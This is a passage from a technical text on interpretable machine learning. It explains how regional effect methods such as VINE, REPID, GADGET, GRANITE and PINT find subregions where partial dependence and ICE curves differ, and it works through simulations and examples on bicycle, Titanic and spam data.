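As the minority in the 80/20 example shrinks, its error grows, but the heterogeneity and the H-statistic fall because they average over all cases. Here the slopes stay at +2 and −3:

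| Minority share | Error in the minority's slope | Heterogeneity | Spread of the global curve | $H_j^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 4.95 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.1% | 4.995 | 0.09 | 1.15 | 0.006 |

When the minority share is 1%, the global curve has the wrong direction for that 1% of cases, yet the feature sits near the bottom right corner of *Effector*'s plane, where a single curve is supposed to be adequate.

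Quartiles are even less sensitive. In the original example, both quartiles of the effect of a one-unit step are +2 because the minority makes up less than a quarter of the rows. Someone who looks only at the quartiles will conclude that all cases respond alike, although the standard deviation of 2 shows that they don't.

An ICE plot can show a single unusual case, but only if that case's curve is drawn. Analysts often plot only a sample of the curves to keep the plot legible, as Goldstein and colleagues did for the wines. If a minority makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 50 curves has about a 61% chance of including no minority cases.

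A simple remedy is to keep the deviations of single cases instead of averaging them. For each case, one can compute

$$d_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\big[c_i(v_k) - m(v_k)\big]^2},$$

which is the typical distance between its centred local effect and the global curve. The heterogeneity score is the root mean square of these numbers, so they cost no extra predictions. With a minority of 1%, $d_i$ is about 0.03 for a majority case and 2.86 for a minority case. Sorting the table by $d_i$ puts the minority at the top, however small it is. Some cases at the top may be there only because the model extrapolates badly for them, so it is worth checking how far their curves extend beyond the data.

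If the group is known in advance, such as patients with a rare condition or applicants from one district, one can compute its mismatch directly, without a search. The number of rows outside the group doesn't dilute this measure.

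## Finding the subregions where the effect differs

When we don't know in advance which group a global curve misdescribes, we have to search for it. To be useful, the subregions we find should be defined by rules short enough that a reader can remember them and quickly tell whether a new case belongs. Each subregion should also contain enough cases for their average to be reliable. Most importantly, the local effects within it should be similar, because otherwise the regional curve hides differences just as the global one did.

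These aims conflict. A subregion with a single case has no heterogeneity, but dividing a table of 500 cases this way would produce 500 curves, which is an ICE plot. Keeping the whole table together requires no rule but leaves all the heterogeneity in place. A search method has to choose a division between these extremes, and it can start from either similar curves or short rules.

### Clustering the curves first

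The software that Goldstein and colleagues wrote for ICE plots can sort the curves into clusters, but they left that function to later research. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, built a complete method on the idea. For each feature, it works as follows:

1. Compute the ICE curves and the slopes along each curve.
2. Group the curves with similar slopes. The clustering starts with every curve on its own and keeps joining the closest groups until the chosen number of clusters is left.
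3. For each cluster, fit a decision tree with a single split that separates its members from all other cases. The split becomes the cluster's rule, such as "weight above 3".
4. Merge clusters whose rules use the same feature and direction and have nearly the same threshold.

VINE draws each cluster's average curve next to the PD curve and prints the cluster's size, its rule and the rule's accuracy. Britton suggests reading the clusters as exceptions, so the global curve applies to a case unless it meets one of the rules.

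The number of clusters is hard to choose. Britton found that some features had five or more distinct patterns, while others produced several clusters with almost the same rule, so the last step merges those clusters. The method also compares every pair of curves, which is about 151 million pairs per feature for the 17,379 rows of the hourly bicycle data.

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, argue that this order of steps can mislead. The clustering looks only at the curves, so there may be no short rule that describes the groups it finds. The rules come afterwards, from a separate tree for each cluster, and they can overlap. Their example is the function

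$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 8X_2 + 8X_2\cdot[X_1 > 0] + 16X_2\cdot[X_3 = 0] + \text{noise},$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are uniform between −1 and 1, and $X_3$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The slope in $X_2$ has four possible values:

| | $X_1 \le 0$ | $X_1 > 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_3 = 0$ | 8 | 16 |
| $X_3 = 1$ | −8 | 0 |

The global slope is 4, which is wrong for every case. The team trained a random forest on 500 draws and applied VINE to $X_2$. With two clusters, VINE separated the cases sensibly by $X_3$. When it started with five clusters and merged them into three, two of the final groups still mixed clearly different curves.

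The table suggests that this is because each of the four slopes takes two conditions to identify, and VINE's rules have only one. If the cases with slope 16 form a cluster, the best rule is either $X_3 = 0$, which also covers the cases with slope 8, or $X_1 > 0$, which also covers those with slope 0. Two clusters with different slopes can therefore get the same rule, and VINE then merges them.

### Searching for the rules directly

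REPID (regional effect plots with implicit interaction detection) tries only divisions of the data that follow a rule on one feature, such as "$X_1$ at or below 0.3". With 500 cases and three numeric features, there are at most 1,497 such divisions, out of about $10^{150}$ ways to divide the cases into two groups, so a computer can try them all. For each one, REPID measures how far the centred ICE curves lie from the average curve of their own group. It keeps the division with the smallest total squared distance, then repeats the search inside each group. The result is a decision tree whose final groups don't overlap and are each defined by a rule.

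In the example, the slopes have a mean squared deviation of 80 from the global slope. Splitting on $X_3$ creates groups with average slopes of 12 and −4. Every case then deviates from its group's average by 4, so the mean square falls to 16. Splitting on $X_1$ at zero would only reduce it to 64. The search therefore splits on $X_3$ first, which removes 80% of the squared heterogeneity, and then splits both groups on $X_1$, which removes the rest. For the random forest, which had learned the function imperfectly, the $X_3$ split removed 83.5% and the $X_1$ splits removed another 14%, so the four regions removed 97.5% in total.

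Each split removes a known share of the heterogeneity, so the shares also show which features are responsible for it. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio tested this on 2,000 simulated cases with ten features, where $X_2$ interacted with five of the others in complicated, nonlinear ways. Over 30 repetitions and with two kinds of models, REPID split only on those five. For one of the models, the H-statistic missed the interaction with $X_1$ in most repetitions, possibly because the large main effect of $X_1$ inflates the statistic's denominator.

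They also applied REPID to a random forest that predicts which *Titanic* passengers survived. The global curve for age falls until about 20 and then flattens. Splits on sex, passenger class, fare and port of embarkation removed 64% of the squared heterogeneity. For men outside first class, the predicted chance of survival drops steeply from birth until age 20 to 30. For women in the upper classes or with expensive tickets, it is high at every age and rises slightly until 30. For women with cheap tickets in the lowest class, it falls with age.

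One weakness of the decision tree is that a small change in the data can change the first split and, with it, every rule further down. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge this, though the shares they attributed to each feature were stable when they repeated their experiments.

### GADGET, step by step

REPID explains one feature at a time and works only with PD. GADGET, short for generalized additive decomposition of global effects, removes both limits. It is the main method in the paper in which Herbinger and colleagues present the sign-flip function. It works like this:

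1. Choose a set $S$ of features to explain and a set $Z$ of features that may define the subregions. The two sets can overlap or be identical.
2. Compute the local effects of every feature in $S$ for every case. These are centred ICE curves for the PD version, slopes for the ALE version and Shapley values for the SHAP version.
3. Take a feature from $Z$ and a threshold, and divide the cases into those at or below the threshold and those above it.
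4. In each of the two parts, measure the remaining heterogeneity of every feature in $S$, and add everything up.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for all features in $Z$ and all thresholds, and keep the split with the smallest sum.
6. Treat each part as a new table and start again at step 3, until a stopping rule applies.

For the PD version, the heterogeneity of feature $j$ that remains in a part $A$ of the data is

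$$R_j(A) = \sum_{v}\sum_{i \in A}\big[c_{ij}(v) - m_{Aj}(v)\big]^2,$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the centred local effect of feature $j$ for case $i$, $m_{Aj}$ is the average of these effects in $A$, and $v$ runs over the values of the feature that occur in $A$. When the tree is finished, the share of heterogeneity it has removed is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{A}\sum_{j\in S} R_j(A)}{\sum_{j \in S} R_j(\text{whole table})},$$

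with $A$ running over the final subregions.

These percentages are reductions in squared distance, so they are larger than the reductions in the typical distance between a local effect and its curve. A 75% reduction only halves the typical distance, and a 90% reduction leaves about a third of it.

A user can stop the tree at a maximum depth or when a region would become too small. A third rule requires each split to remove at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the heterogeneity that the previous split removed. Herbinger and colleagues recommend a depth of 3 to 6 and a $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 0.25. Deeper trees leave less heterogeneity, but a tree of depth 6 can have 64 regions, and few readers will study 64 curves for one feature.

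### One split for the sign-flip function

In the sign-flip function, the slope in $X_1$ is +3 if $X_3$ is positive and −3 otherwise, and $X_2$ has no effect. Suppose GADGET has to explain $X_1$ and may split on the other two features. Wherever it splits $X_2$, both parts contain equal numbers of rising and falling curves, so nothing improves. If it splits $X_3$ at a positive threshold $t$, the upper part contains only rising curves, but some rising curves remain among the falling ones in the lower part. The share of squared heterogeneity that remains is

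$$\frac{2t}{1+t}.$$

This is 67% at $t = 0.5$, 18% at $t = 0.1$ and zero at $t = 0$. By symmetry, the same happens for negative $t$, so $t = 0$ is clearly the best threshold.

On the neural network trained with 500 draws, Herbinger and colleagues let all three features serve both purposes. GADGET made a single split at $X_3 = -0.003$, which removed between 98% and 99% of the squared heterogeneity of $X_1$. The curves for $X_3$ improved as well, because their jump at zero now lies on the border between the regions. Up to a constant, the network is now close to a sum of straight lines in each region:

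$$-2.90\,x_1 + 1.05\,x_3 \quad\text{below the split}, \qquad 2.93\,x_1 + 1.07\,x_3 \quad\text{above it}.$$

The true coefficients are −3 and +3 for $x_1$, and 1 for $x_3$. The global curve for $X_1$ was flat, but a reader can learn almost everything about what the network does from these two lines.

### What the method guarantees

Herbinger and colleagues prove that, after enough splits, the heterogeneity of every feature in $S$ falls to zero in every final region, provided that $Z$ contains all the features that interact with those in $S$ and the local effects satisfy local decomposability, as centred ICE curves do. If $Z$ omits any of these interacting features, splitting may not reduce the heterogeneity. In the sign-flip function, for example, splitting only on $X_2$ never improves the curve for $X_1$, however deep the tree grows.

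The theorem doesn't limit the number of regions. With enough splits, every region shrinks to a single case, which has no heterogeneity by definition, so the practical question is how much heterogeneity a few splits can remove.

The search is also greedy, so it picks the best split at each step without looking ahead. For example, a feature's slope might be +1 if $x_2$ and $x_3$ have the same sign and −1 if they don't, with both spread evenly around zero. Splitting on either $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone leaves an equal mixture of the two slopes on both sides, and separating them takes both splits. A rule that requires a minimum gain from the first split would stop the search immediately and leave the misleading global curve in place. Without such a rule, chance differences in the data determine the first threshold, and the tree probably needs more than the four regions that would suffice. If the heterogeneity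 score is high but the search produces no split, it is therefore worth trying pairs of conditions.

### Nested interactions

A harder simulation tests whether GADGET finds interactions that exist only inside a subregion. It has five independent features and 1,000 cases. The slope in $x_1$ depends on the other four:

| Region | Share of cases | Slope in $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3 \le 0$, $x_4 \le 0$ | 25% | 4 |
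| $x_3 \le 0$, $x_4 > 0$ | 25% | 1 |
| $x_3 > 0$, $x_5 \le 0$, $x_2 > 0$ | 12.5% | −1 |
| $x_3 > 0$, $x_5 \le 0$, $x_2 \le 0$ | 12.5% | −3 |
| $x_3 > 0$, $x_5 > 0$ | 25% | −5 |

The correct tree splits first on $x_3$, then on $x_4$ in one half and $x_5$ in the other, and finally on $x_2$ in one of the quarters. Herbinger and colleagues repeated the experiment 30 times with a random forest and with XGBoost, a program for gradient boosted trees. They compared PD, ALE and two versions of Shapley values, one recalculated inside each region after every split and the other calculated once on the whole table.

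All four methods split on $x_3$ first in every repetition. They differed from the second level on:

| Local effects | Second-level splits found, XGBoost | Median number of regions, XGBoost | Median number of regions, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 90% | 5 | 5 |
| ALE | 93% | 7 | 9 |
| Shapley, recalculated | 87% | 5 | 5 |
| Shapley, not recalculated | 10% | 2 | 2 |

The ALE version found the right splits but often produced more than the five true regions, with 16 in one repetition. With the random forest, most methods had more trouble finding the second level of splits. The PD version, for example, split on $x_4$ in 63% of repetitions and on $x_5$ in 73%.

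Shapley values calculated from the whole table do badly because they give a feature only a third of a three-way interaction. The effect of $x_4$ on the slope is such an interaction, since it exists only where $x_3$ is at or below zero. Recalculating the values within that half turns it into a two-way interaction but takes more computing time.

The size of the gap also depends on the stopping rule. In the true function, each second-level split removes 12.5% of what the first split removed, just above the experiment's 10% minimum. With Shapley values from the whole table, the figure is about 9%, just below the minimum. With a slightly lower $\gamma$, this version might also have kept splitting, while a $\gamma$ of 0.15, which Herbinger and colleagues use for the bicycle data, would probably have stopped all four methods after the first split. Anyone using a regional tree on real data should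 therefore try more than one value of $\gamma$ before concluding that there are no further regions.

### Bicycles and spam

For the hourly bicycle data, Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest with ten features. They used the ALE version of GADGET because the season, the temperature and the perceived temperature are strongly correlated. Before splitting the data, they ran a permutation procedure called PINT, which found substantial interactions only for the hour and the working-day indicator, so these two features made up both $S$ and $Z$. GADGET split the table once, on the working-day indicator, which removed 88% of the two features' squared heterogeneity.

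The typical deviation is still about a third of what it was, and what remains is most visible on working days. When the team added temperature to both sets, GADGET split the working days again by temperature. This reduced the heterogeneity of the hour's effect by a further 15%, but that of temperature's effect by only 3%. If the effect of temperature depends on the hour, dividing the days into warm and cold ones doesn't make that effect more similar across hours. A feature can thus be useful for defining regions even if its own curves are no more alike within them.

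Unusually, this forest's features include the number of casual riders, which is part of the count it predicts. Britton removed that column from the same data for a similar reason. Many other models also show the split on working days, so it is hardly in doubt, but the 88% figure is specific to this forest.

The second real table contains 4,601 e-mails with 57 numeric features, mostly the frequencies of certain words and characters. A random forest classifies the e-mails as spam or not with an error of 4.8%. Trying every split with 57 features is slow and can produce regions based on noise, so Herbinger and colleagues filtered the features in two steps. They first ranked the features by the heterogeneity of their ICE curves and kept the 30 above the point where the scores level off near zero. They then used PINT to reduce the 30 to 12.

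With at least 100 e-mails per region, GADGET found five regions and reduced the squared heterogeneity of the 12 features by 67%. The first split was on the frequency of dollar signs, and later splits used long runs of capital letters, exclamation marks and the word "remove". Among e-mails with few dollar signs and no long runs of capitals, most of which the forest classifies as harmless, frequent use of "remove" or "credit" makes a spam classification more likely.

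The filtering reduces the number of plots from 57 to 12, but each plot now has five curves, for a total of 60. The typical deviation from these curves is still 57% of what it was for the global ones. For a model with this many interactions, a small set of regions describes the effects better than the global curves do, but still only roughly.

### One tree per feature or one tree for all

REPID grows a separate tree for each feature, so the regions for age can differ from those for income. GADGET can grow a single tree for all features in $S$. The choice affects how accurate each curve is and how easily people can read the curves together.

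Take the model

$$f(x) = 3x_1 \cdot \text{sign}(x_2) + x_3\cdot\text{sign}(x_4),$$

with independent features, all uniform between −1 and 1, and suppose that the aim is to explain $x_1$ and $x_3$. With separate trees, $x_1$ gets two regions based on $x_2$, and $x_3$ gets two regions based on $x_4$. That makes four curves, all exact. A shared tree needs four regions and therefore eight curves, half of which are duplicates.

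A shared tree may also stop too early. Its first split is on $x_2$, because the interaction of $x_1$ is three times as strong and counts nine times as much after squaring. This split removes 90% of the total heterogeneity. Each of the next two splits would remove 5%, about one eighteenth of what the first removed, so any $\gamma$ in the recommended range stops the tree. The report would then show 90% of the heterogeneity removed, although the curve for $x_3$ is still flat and wrong for nearly every case. With a shared tree, it is important to check the percentage for each feature as well as the total.

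A shared tree has the advantage of describing the model one region at a time. If the tree has removed all interactions, the model inside a region is a constant plus one curve per feature, as in a GAM, so a reader can add these up to get the prediction. Curves from separate trees generally don't add up to the prediction. In the sign-flip function, the trees for $X_1$ and $X_3$ each attribute the whole interaction to their own feature, so adding their curves counts it twice.

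Separate trees are thus better for a question about one feature, such as how age affects predicted risk. A shared tree is better for describing a whole model in a few parts, as long as the important features are involved in the same interactions. The hour of the day and the working-day indicator meet this condition because they mainly interact with each other.

### Splitting where explanations disagree

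Disagreement between methods about a feature can also help find the regions. If a model has no interactions and its features are independent, PD, Shapley values and centred ICE curves all attribute the same amount to a feature in each prediction. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) looks for regions in which this is at least approximately true. It builds on FD-Trees (Laberge, Pequignot and others, 2024). FD-Trees also divide the data with a decision tree, and they use the functional decomposition to reduce disagreement between PD, Shapley values and permutation importance (the loss of accuracy after shuffling a feature's column).

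GRANITE distinguishes three types of feature effect by how they handle interactions. The pure effect excludes them, as the centred PD curve does when features are independent. The partial effect includes a share of each interaction, as Shapley values do. The full effect includes them entirely, as a centred ICE curve does at the case's own feature value. The full effect minus the pure effect is the sum of all interaction terms that contain the feature, so a tree that makes the two effects agree removes those interactions. GRANITE includes REPID and GADGET as special cases.

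The toy model in the paper is

$$f(X) = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4,$$

where $X_1$ is normally distributed around zero, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. $X_4$ is normally distributed around the value of $X_3$, so those two features are correlated. For $X_1$, the three effects in the whole table are

$$\text{pure: } 0, \qquad \text{partial: } 1.5\,x_1x_2, \qquad \text{full: } 3\,x_1x_2.$$

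After a split on $X_2$, all three equal $3x_1$ in one region and $-3x_1$ in the other.

The methods disagree about $X_4$ for another reason. $X_4$ interacts with nothing, and PD gives it a line with slope 2. A marginal plot averages the predictions of nearby cases, so it also includes the contribution of $X_3$ and its curve isn't straight. Splitting on $X_3$ removes this disagreement, because $X_3$ is constant within each region. GRANITE can search for splits that remove either kind of disagreement, but only those that remove disagreement caused by interactions find subregions where the effect differs. The local effect of $X_4$ has slope 2 for every case in the table, so its global PD curve was already exact before the split on $X_3$. To interpret regions from GRANITE, a reader needs to know which kind of disagreement they remove.

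On the hourly bicycle data, Herbinger and colleagues measured how much of the disagreement between ICE and PD remained on rows not used to choose the regions. For boosted trees, 30% remained with a tree of depth 1, 12% with depth 2 and 4% with depth 3, which allows up to eight regions. The results for a neural network and a random forest were within four percentage points of these. This is stronger evidence than a percentage computed on the rows used to choose the splits, since a tree can always fit some of the noise in those rows. Memory use grows with the square of the number of rows, so the team used samples of 1,000 to 2,000 rows to find the regions.

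### Smooth interactions

In all the simulated examples so far, the slope changes abruptly at a threshold, which suits a decision tree. In many models it changes gradually. A simple example is $f = x_1x_2$, with independent features that are both uniform between −1 and 1. The slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, so two cases share a curve only if they have the same value of $x_2$, and no finite number of regions can represent the effect exactly.

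With $K$ regions of equal width along $x_2$, the slopes in each region still spread over an interval of length $2/K$. The typical deviation from the regional curve is $1/K$ of its original size, and the squared heterogeneity is $1/K^2$:

| Regions | Squared heterogeneity removed | Typical deviation left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 25% |
| 8 | 98% | 12.5% |

Two regions are enough to show that the slope is negative for low $x_2$ and positive for high $x_2$, which may be all a reader needs. But the regional slopes are −0.5 and +0.5, while cases just on either side of the border have slopes close to zero. A reader could easily conclude that the slope jumps at $x_2 = 0$, although the model has no threshold there. With two smooth partners, as in $x_1(x_2 + x_3)$, the tree has to split on both, and removing 94% of the variation in the slope takes 16 regions instead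 of four.

The stopping rule is also sensitive to $\gamma$ here. When a tree keeps halving the range of $x_2$, each split removes one eighth of what the split above it removed. With $\gamma = 0.15$, the tree stops at two regions. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the rule never stops the tree, so the number of regions depends entirely on the limits for depth and size. Herbinger and colleagues warn that a small $\gamma$ can cause this problem when interactions are smooth.

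In one of their experiments, the target contains the smooth interaction $-2x_1x_2$, and any feature can define regions, including the ones being explained. With 300 cases, the PD version needed a median of four regions to remove 94% of the squared heterogeneity of $x_1$ and 84% of that of $x_2$. The ALE version needed seven or eight to remove 83% of each.

Part of PD's advantage comes from the way it measures heterogeneity. When the tree splits on $x_1$ itself, each case's curve covers only half the range of $x_1$ and, once recentred, lies closer to the average. For the product $x_1x_2$, one split of $x_1$ at zero removes 87.5% of the measured heterogeneity of $x_1$, although the slopes in $x_1$ vary as much as before. The ALE version compares slopes directly, so the same split leaves its score for $x_1$ unchanged. A large percentage reduction in a feature's heterogeneity is therefore convincing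 only if it comes from splits on other features.

One way to present a smooth interaction honestly is to use few regions and show how much the effect still varies within each. GADGET's PD plots shade a band around each regional curve, extending 1.96 standard deviations of the local effects to either side. A wide band means the curve still averages different effects.

Another way is to leave some interactions in place and plot them. Herbinger and colleagues can restrict GRANITE to interactions among three or more features. They demonstrate this on the function

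$$F(X) = (X_1 + 0.7X_1X_2)\cdot[X_3 \ge 0] + (-X_1 + 0.7X_1X_4)\cdot[X_3 < 0].$$

A tree built to remove every interaction would have to cut $X_2$ and $X_4$ into many slices. The restricted version splits once, at $X_3 = 0$, and describes each region with main effects and one smooth interaction between two features. In the bicycle data, it splits on the working-day indicator and shows the joint effect of hour and temperature as a coloured surface. Temperature matters most at commuting times on working days and in the afternoon on days off. Readers have to interpret a surface instead of a curve, and choosing which pairs of features to keep together is still an open problem.

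## Telling a real difference from an artefact

A search for subregions almost always finds some. Flexible models rarely have perfectly parallel local effects, even for a feature that interacts with nothing in the process behind the data, so some split will nearly always reduce the heterogeneity a little. When two regional curves differ, there are four possible reasons, and several can apply at once:

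| Why the local effects seem to differ | Does the model behave this way? | Does the world? |
|---|---|---|
| The world contains an interaction, and the model learned it | Yes | Yes |
| The model learned an interaction that the world does not contain | Yes | No |
| The curves pass through combinations of features without data | Only for inputs that hardly occur | Unknown |
| The curves are noisy estimates from a limited number of rows | Not to this extent | Unknown |

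Which of these differences are artefacts depends on the question being asked. An auditor of a credit model should report the first two kinds, since the model applies both to applicants, and be suspicious of the last two. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug works better for some patients can use only the first kind, and can inspect only the table and the fitted model.

### Correlated features and the wrong split

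Extrapolation can make a search for subregions split on the wrong feature. Herbinger and colleagues tested this with the sign-flip function, where the slope in $X_1$ is +3 if $X_3$ is positive and −3 otherwise. They drew 1,000 cases at each of four correlations between $X_1$ and $X_3$, and fitted a small neural network and a GAM that included the correct interaction term. They then checked whether GADGET, which splits the data where this most reduces the spread of the local effects, split on $X_3$, and repeated the experiment 30 times.

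Up to a correlation of 0.7, GADGET always split on $X_3$ and nothing else. At 0.9, the result depended on the type of local effect:

| Local effects | Correct first split, GAM | Correct first split, neural network | Range of thresholds, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 97% | 70% | 0.19 |
| SHAP | 100% | 97% | 0.15 |
| ALE | 100% | 100% | 0.10 |

With the neural network, the PD version chose the wrong first feature, $X_1$, in 30% of the repetitions, and the ALE version never did.

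The mistake arises because $X_1$ and $X_3$ are strongly correlated. They have the same sign in about 89% of cases, so splitting on either one produces nearly the same two groups. When the signs match, the interaction $3x_1\cdot\text{sign}(x_3)$ equals $3|x_1|$, which is a curve in $X_1$ alone. The network has few cases that distinguish the interaction from this curve, so its predictions for rare combinations of $X_1$ and $X_3$ are poorly supported, yet PD gives them full weight. The GAM's predictions are more constrained because its formula already has the right form.

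The network's mean squared error on new data was 0.104 when the features had a correlation of 0.9. This was close to the noise variance of 0.09 and lower than the 0.152 it reached with independent features, so its accuracy did not indicate a problem.

An ICE plot with dots at the cases' actual feature values can show where a model is extrapolating. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest to predict diabetes in 332 Pima people, 109 of whom had the disease. The predicted risk rises with triceps skin thickness, much more for some people than for others. Most of the steepest curves belong to younger people, but the data contain almost no young people with thick skin at the triceps, so the effect there is an extrapolation. A search for subregions could still easily return "younger people" as a group with a strong effect.

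Extrapolation doesn't always create a false difference. In one of Goldstein and colleagues' simulations, the target is $10X_1^2$ plus a step in $X_2$, and no case has positive values of both features. A random forest continued the parabola into the empty region, which happens to be correct. Another learner might have continued it differently, and no one could have told from the data which was right.

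### A stand-in for the true partner

A model can also learn an interaction with the wrong feature among cases that do occur. In another simulation by Herbinger and colleagues, the target is

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2x_1x_2,$$

where $x_3$ is a copy of $x_2$ with a little noise, so that the two have a correlation of about 0.9. A fourth feature has no effect. The only interaction is between $x_1$ and $x_2$, but because $x_3$ is so similar to $x_2$, a model can share the interaction out between them:

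$$-2x_1x_2 \;\approx\; -2x_1\,(0.75\,x_2 + 0.25\,x_3).$$

The two sides typically differ by 0.09. The fitted model was a support vector machine, which produces smooth prediction functions. Its typical error on new data was about 0.17, so it would be hard to tell from its accuracy that a quarter of the interaction was in the wrong place.

When GADGET could split on any feature, it split on $x_3$ for PD, ALE and SHAP, with both 300 and 500 cases. Sometimes it even split on the irrelevant fourth feature. The H-statistic didn't help much in choosing features beforehand, because it was above zero for the fourth feature too, and whether it excluded $x_3$ depended on an arbitrary threshold.

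The interaction with $x_3$ is a real property of the model, and it will affect predictions if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are no longer closely correlated in new data, but it is an error as a description of the world. Temperature and "feeling temperature" in the bicycle data present the same problem. If a search shows that the effect of the hour depends on one of them, it could equally well depend on the other.

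When the stand-in is less perfect, one can identify the correct pair by fitting two GAMs, each with a single pairwise term ($x_1$ and $x_2$ in one, $x_1$ and $x_3$ in the other), and comparing their errors on new rows. In this simulation, the GAM with the correct pair can fit the target exactly, while the other has a typical error of about 0.3.

### PINT: comparing with shuffled targets

Even without correlations, a flexible model fits some of the noise in its training data, and this creates heterogeneity. PINT (permutation-based interaction detection) estimates how much to expect:

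1. Fit the model to the real table and compute the heterogeneity of every feature.
2. Shuffle the target column, so that each row keeps its features but gets the target of a random row.
3. Refit the same type of model to the shuffled table.
4. Compute the heterogeneity of every feature in the new model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 100 or 200 times.
6. Keep a feature if its heterogeneity in the real model exceeds roughly 95% of its values from the shuffled tables.

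Shuffling the target removes every relationship between the features and the target but leaves the features as correlated as before. Any heterogeneity in a model refitted to the shuffled data must come from noise and from how the learner handles features with those correlations. Herbinger and colleagues considered shuffling the feature instead. That would take more computing, and it would break the feature's correlations with the other features, so the comparison could no longer account for the model using one correlated feature in place of another.

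In the simulation above, PINT rejected $x_3$ and the fourth feature every time and kept $x_1$ and $x_2$ almost every time, with a few exceptions for ALE. With 300 cases, selecting features this way reduced the median number of PD regions from four to three. The regions removed 92% of the squared heterogeneity of $x_1$, compared with 94% without this selection.

Herbinger and colleagues call PINT a procedure because it is not a formal statistical test. A formal test would require knowing how the heterogeneity varies when feature $j$ has no interactions, and infinitely many kinds of data meet that condition. For example, the target could depend strongly on $j$ by itself, or on interactions among the other features. Shuffling produces only one kind, in which the target depends on none of the features.

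They prove two guarantees under added conditions. The first limits false alarms. If feature $j$ has no interactions in the true function, the probability that PINT keeps it is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen level, usually 5%, and

$$\varepsilon = \max_{t>0}\Big[P\big(R_j > t\big) - P\big(\tilde R_j > t\big)\Big].$$

Here $R_j$ is the squared heterogeneity in a model of the real data, and $\tilde R_j$ is the same quantity for shuffled data. The extra term is zero if real data are no more likely than shuffled data to produce a large false heterogeneity. This condition often holds, because a learner with real effects to fit uses less of its flexibility to fit noise.

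The guarantee fails when an approximation to the true function is easier to learn than the function itself. In the counterexample, the target is $\beta x_1 \exp(x_2)$ plus noise, and $x_3$ is almost exactly $\exp(x_2)$. The product $x_1x_3$ therefore closely approximates a more complicated function of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The model tends to learn the product, and PINT keeps $x_3$ in more than 5% of repetitions.

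The second guarantee is that the probability of missing a true interaction goes to zero as the table grows. This requires that the learner's predictions on shuffled data approach a constant and that the learner capture at least some of the interaction in the real data.

To check the error rates, Herbinger and colleagues ran PINT 1,000 times at each of 13 interaction strengths. Each run had 500 cases, four independent features and the target $\beta x_1x_2$ plus noise. With $\beta = 0$, PINT kept each feature in about 5% of runs, as it should. As $\beta$ increased to 3, the rate for $x_1$ and $x_2$ rose to nearly 100%, and the rate for the two irrelevant features fell to zero.

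A false-alarm rate below 5% suggests that PINT's threshold is too high when the features have strong effects. Shuffling the target keeps all of its variance but turns it into noise, so the refitted models can show more false heterogeneity than the real model would. A weak interaction alongside strong main effects may therefore fall below the threshold. In the random forest for hourly bicycle rentals, temperature had a p-value close to 1, although splitting the data on temperature made the hour's effect more uniform. A high p-value is therefore poor evidence that a feature has no interactions.

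Further simulations, also with 1,000 repetitions each, varied the correlation between $x_2$ and its stand-in $x_3$. When the main effects were linear, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% even at a correlation of 0.9. When they were curved, the rate exceeded 5% at that correlation and was highest for PD with strong interactions. PINT is therefore least reliable when features are highly correlated, although that is when people most need it.

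Testing more features also makes false rejections more likely, so *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) recommends controlling the overall error rate. PINT tested 30 features of the spam data at the 5% level, so it could have kept one or two by chance even if none had interactions. It kept 12, so most of them probably do have interactions. The simplest correction would divide 5% by 30, but PINT would then need at least 599 shuffles, because 200 can't produce a p-value that small.

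### Finding the real plot in a line-up

Goldstein and colleagues use human eyesight for the same purpose. Their line-up test hides the real ICE plot among plots from data without the interaction, and a viewer has to pick out the one that looks different:

1. Fit an additive model $g(x_j) + h(x_{-j})$ to the table, where $h$ may contain any interactions among the other features. Keep its predictions and its errors.
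2. Create a new target by adding randomly redrawn errors to these predictions. (If some cases are noisier than others, keep each case's own error and only flip its sign at random.)
3. Refit the original type of model to the new target and draw its ICE plot for feature $j$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 such plots, and place the real one among them at random.
5. Ask somebody to find the plot that differs from the rest.

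A viewer who guesses will pick the real plot one time in 20, so a correct choice corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. This holds only if the viewer has not seen the real plot before.

The real plot was easy to identify for the treatment in the depression trial, but harder for the pH of Portuguese white wines, where two plots stood out and only one was real. Goldstein and colleagues consider the wine result modest evidence at best, although the curves had looked impressive on their own.

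The line-up makes a fairer comparison than PINT because its artificial data keep all the main effects and the interactions among other features. This should also help with stand-ins. In a line-up for $x_3$ in the earlier simulation, the 19 artificial tables would still contain the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the refitted models would again shift part of it to $x_3$, and the real plot wouldn't stand out. The result depends on how well the additive model fits, and each feature needs its own line-up. Comparing heterogeneity scores across the 20 models could avoid relying on a viewer.

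### How noisy the curves are

*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, by Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, breaks down the error of PD and ALE curves. The reference is the curve that one would get from the true function with unlimited data. At each feature value, the expected squared distance from that curve is

$$(\text{model bias} + \text{estimation bias})^2 + \text{model variance} + \text{estimation variance}.$$

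Model bias is the error that remains after averaging the curves of many models, each trained on a fresh sample. Model variance is how much those curves vary from one training sample to the next. The two estimation terms come from computing the curve with a limited number of rows. Estimation variance is proportional to $1/n$ for PD with $n$ rows. For ALE with $K$ intervals, it is roughly proportional to $K/n$, because each step of the curve uses only the rows in one interval.

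PD has no estimation bias if it is computed on rows that were not used to train the model. ALE still has some, because it divides the feature into intervals and some of them may be empty. Some practitioners prefer to use the training rows because there are more of them, while others worry that an overfitted model will distort the estimated effect on those rows.

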